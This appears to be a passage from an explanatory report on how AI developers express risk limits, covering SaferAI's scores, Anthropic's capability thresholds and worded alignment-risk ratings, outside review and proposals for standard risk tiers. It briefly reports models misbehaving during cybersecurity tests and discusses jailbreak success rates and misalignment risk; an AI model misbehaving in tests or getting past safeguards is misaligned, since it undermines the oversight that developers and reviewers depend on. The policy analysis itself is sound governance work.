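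SaferAI scored Meta 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13% on setting a risk tolerance, its term for a risk threshold. Almost all the other companies scored below 10%. One criterion requires a tolerance stated at least in words, and describing a scenario is enough. Meta scored 75% on it for listing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. Another criterion requires severity combined with probability. No company met it. OpenAI received 10% for defining severe harm in numbers, but it didn't give the probability it would accept.

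SaferAI scored whether a company had made a commitment, not whether the commitment was a good one. A company that announced it would accept a 10% yearly chance of a million deaths could score well on the probability criterion. The scores also depend on what the assessors count. SaferAI gave Meta 21% overall, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers factors such as safety research, gave it 5%. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that SaferAI assessed.

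Companies do use some numbers. In the table, Anthropic's numbers come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the tests on that model, and the others come from the policies that SaferAI assessed.

| Company | Number or level | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress | Speed of research |
| OpenAI | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Speed of research |
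| Google DeepMind | Security levels defined by the research organisation RAND | Protection against theft of the model |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | Severity |

None of these is a probability of harm. A number can be precise and easy to check but still measure only a proxy for harm. SaferAI found that no company had set a limit on how often attempts to trick its model into answering a dangerous question succeed. If a company promised to keep that rate below 1%, somebody who made 300 independent attempts at a 1% success rate would still have a 95% chance of getting an answer. Whether the answer led to any deaths would depend on what else that person could do.

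Opus 5 shows that a company can have many test scores and still need a lot of judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Opus 5 scored above the cutoff for the top quarter of 57 human participants. It also passed the benchmark in a second test, on predicting how viruses assemble. Anthropic had described both tests as necessary but insufficient signs of danger, so passing them didn't settle whether Opus 5 had crossed CB-2.

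Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was below CB-2, partly because of a small experiment in which models had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. An earlier model, Mythos 5, delivered all 30 in its single run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in another, where it went silent for the last eight hours. Zvi was unconvinced, arguing in *Claude Opus 5*, a newsletter review of the system card, that a smart user wouldn't let a model sit idle for eight hours in such an expensive study. Three runs are weak evidence either way. If Anthropic had specified beforehand which results would count as crossing CB-2, critics could have checked the verdict instead of debating what a smart user would do.

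Companies can also rewrite a limit. According to SaferAI, xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final policy, published that August, left the thresholds out. That doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but outsiders could notice that the model had exceeded thresholds that were later removed only because the draft had been specific. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's new policy of February 2026 broke promises that many people had relied on, and that the policy's basic design principle is flexibility.

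Some limits depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's old one both allowed the company to judge its safeguards partly by what other developers were doing. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add little risk. Stating the limit as a number doesn't solve this problem. If five companies release models one after another, and each model adds 0.1 percentage points to the existing risk, all five can meet a limit of 0.1 points of added risk while the total rises by 0.5 points.

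### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also uses words to rate alignment risk, the risk that a model causes a catastrophe by acting in ways its developers didn't intend. The ratings below come from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which covered the closely related risk of sabotage, and from later system cards, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Rating |
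|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | Very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models" |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | Very low |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "Low rather than very low" |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Low |

The ratings don't show that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the risk as remaining low, as the company had found in August. Among these cards, the change first appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where the company attributes it to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

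The two ratings are on the same scale, since Anthropic wrote "low rather than very low", but it reached them differently. It rated Opus 5 by comparing it with an earlier model, Fable 5, whose risk it had judged to be very low, and found nothing more worrying in Opus 5. The rating for Opus 5.5 follows a Risk Report, a broader document covering all of Anthropic's models at the time. Anthropic expects to publish these reports every three to six months.

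Rating models by comparison with earlier ones can hide a gradual rise in risk. If five successive models are each 50% riskier than the one before, no single increase looks large, but the fifth model is 7.6 times as risky as the model before the first. Anthropic did disclose some increases within "very low", as the entry for Sonnet 5 shows. Zvi quotes a similar qualification for Opus 5, that its risk was higher than that of models released before the Mythos Preview model. These comparisons show that risk rose, but not by how much.

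The system card summaries give the ratings without a probability. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section of definitions and builds its overall rating from a chain of claims whose likelihood is expressed in words. One claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

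How strongly they support it depends on how much they overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and someone with no evidence would start from 50%. If the four claims rest on independent evidence, their odds multiply:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{7}{13} \times \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.018$$

The probability is then about 2%. If they all draw on the same evidence, it could be as high as 20%. These numbers are illustrative, but a reader can't check the step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" without supplying numbers like them.

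The reason for the September change raises a further difficulty, because Anthropic's single word reflects both likelihood and confidence. The climate panel reports the two separately, so it can lower its confidence in a likelihood without changing the likelihood. Raising a rating because of uncertainty can still make sense. If an estimate has a median of 0.1% and a typical error of a factor of three, its mean is about 0.18%. If the typical error grows to a factor of ten, the mean rises to about 1.4%, although the median stays the same. If a company published both the median and the range, readers could see which had changed.

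The new rating didn't stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and an outsider can't tell from the word "low" how much further the risk would have to rise to stop a release. But the company published a worse rating when it could have kept the old one, which is some evidence that companies don't always stretch a word in their own favour.

Whether outside review can test a worded rating depends on the review's terms. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August ratings for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. The EU's Code sets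 stricter terms for outside tests of released models. Companies must give independent evaluators free access and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

### Fixing the response in advance

Campos and colleagues (2025), whose framework SaferAI used for its criteria, want companies to state the probability and severity of harm they will accept and then translate these into pairs of measurable conditions. For example, if a model reaches a certain score on hacking problems, attempts to get past its safeguards must succeed less than 1% of the time. The company must show through risk modelling that each pair keeps the risk within the level it accepts, and must pause if it can't meet the second condition.

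With such a pair, the directors have much less to decide on the day. But justifying the pair requires the same uncertain risk estimates as justifying a numerical limit. SaferAI found that no company had shown convincingly that its safeguards would keep risk within its stated tolerance, though it acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company could still adopt the pairs before it can justify them numerically, as long as it doesn't present them as proof that the risk is acceptable.

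SaferAI notes that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own policy. Unless the law also requires measurable limits, the fine gives companies a reason to write vague policies, because a company can clearly break a promise to keep a success rate below 1% but can hardly break a statement that it "may consider" further safeguards.

Companies' limits are also hard to compare. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) convened experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to lay the groundwork for standard risk tiers. It argues that the variety of approaches has allowed useful experiments but makes it hard to see the overall risk or how much each developer adds to it. Suppose ten companies each rate their yearly risk of causing a catastrophe as "low". If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a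 year is nearly 10% if "low" means 1%, and about 1% if it means 0.1%. With a shared definition, a regulator could at least do this calculation.

A shared scale also makes it harder for a company to redefine a word when a model approaches the limit. But companies might agree only on tiers that the least cautious of them can accept, and a standard adopted too early could lock in poor measures. The Initiative wants to leave room for innovation and accepts that a complete standard needs more work. One compromise would be to standardise what each tier means in terms of probability and number of deaths, but let companies use different tests to decide which tier a model is in.

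### Testing which form binds

Numbers have clearly failed to restrain some organisations, such as NASA, whose managers put the Space Shuttle's risk about 1,000 times lower than its engineers did. The record of how often worded limits fail is less clear, partly because it is hard to show that someone has broken one.

Researchers could test this with teams of professionals who earn a bonus if they approve a project. Every team would receive the same evidence, which implies a risk twice the intended limit. Each team's limit would be a number, a range, words with written definitions or a capability threshold. In half the teams, the people who make the decision would also estimate the risk, and in the other half, separate people who earn no bonus would estimate it. If teams keep to a numerical limit only when the estimators are independent, a regulator should worry more about who makes the estimate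 than about the form of the limit. To detect a fall in wrongful approvals from 40% to 30%, the researchers would need about 350 teams for each form they compare.

Records of real decisions would be more convincing. If companies lower their estimates to meet a limit, too many should fall just below it. Suppose regulators collect 50 estimates that lie within a factor of two of a limit. If companies hadn't adjusted them, regulators might expect roughly equal numbers on each side. A count of 40 below and 10 above would then be very unlikely by chance.

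A company that adds safeguards until its estimate passes is doing what the limit is meant to achieve. To identify such cases, regulators would need the estimates from before and after each change, and the reason for the change. A fall from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 is a success if the company blocked half of all misuse, but it needs an outside check if the team instead decided that there were only ten criminal groups. For limits set in words, the record would include a private numerical estimate from each assessor, made before the directors chose the word. Regulators could then see whether "low" gradually came to cover higher estimates as releases approached.
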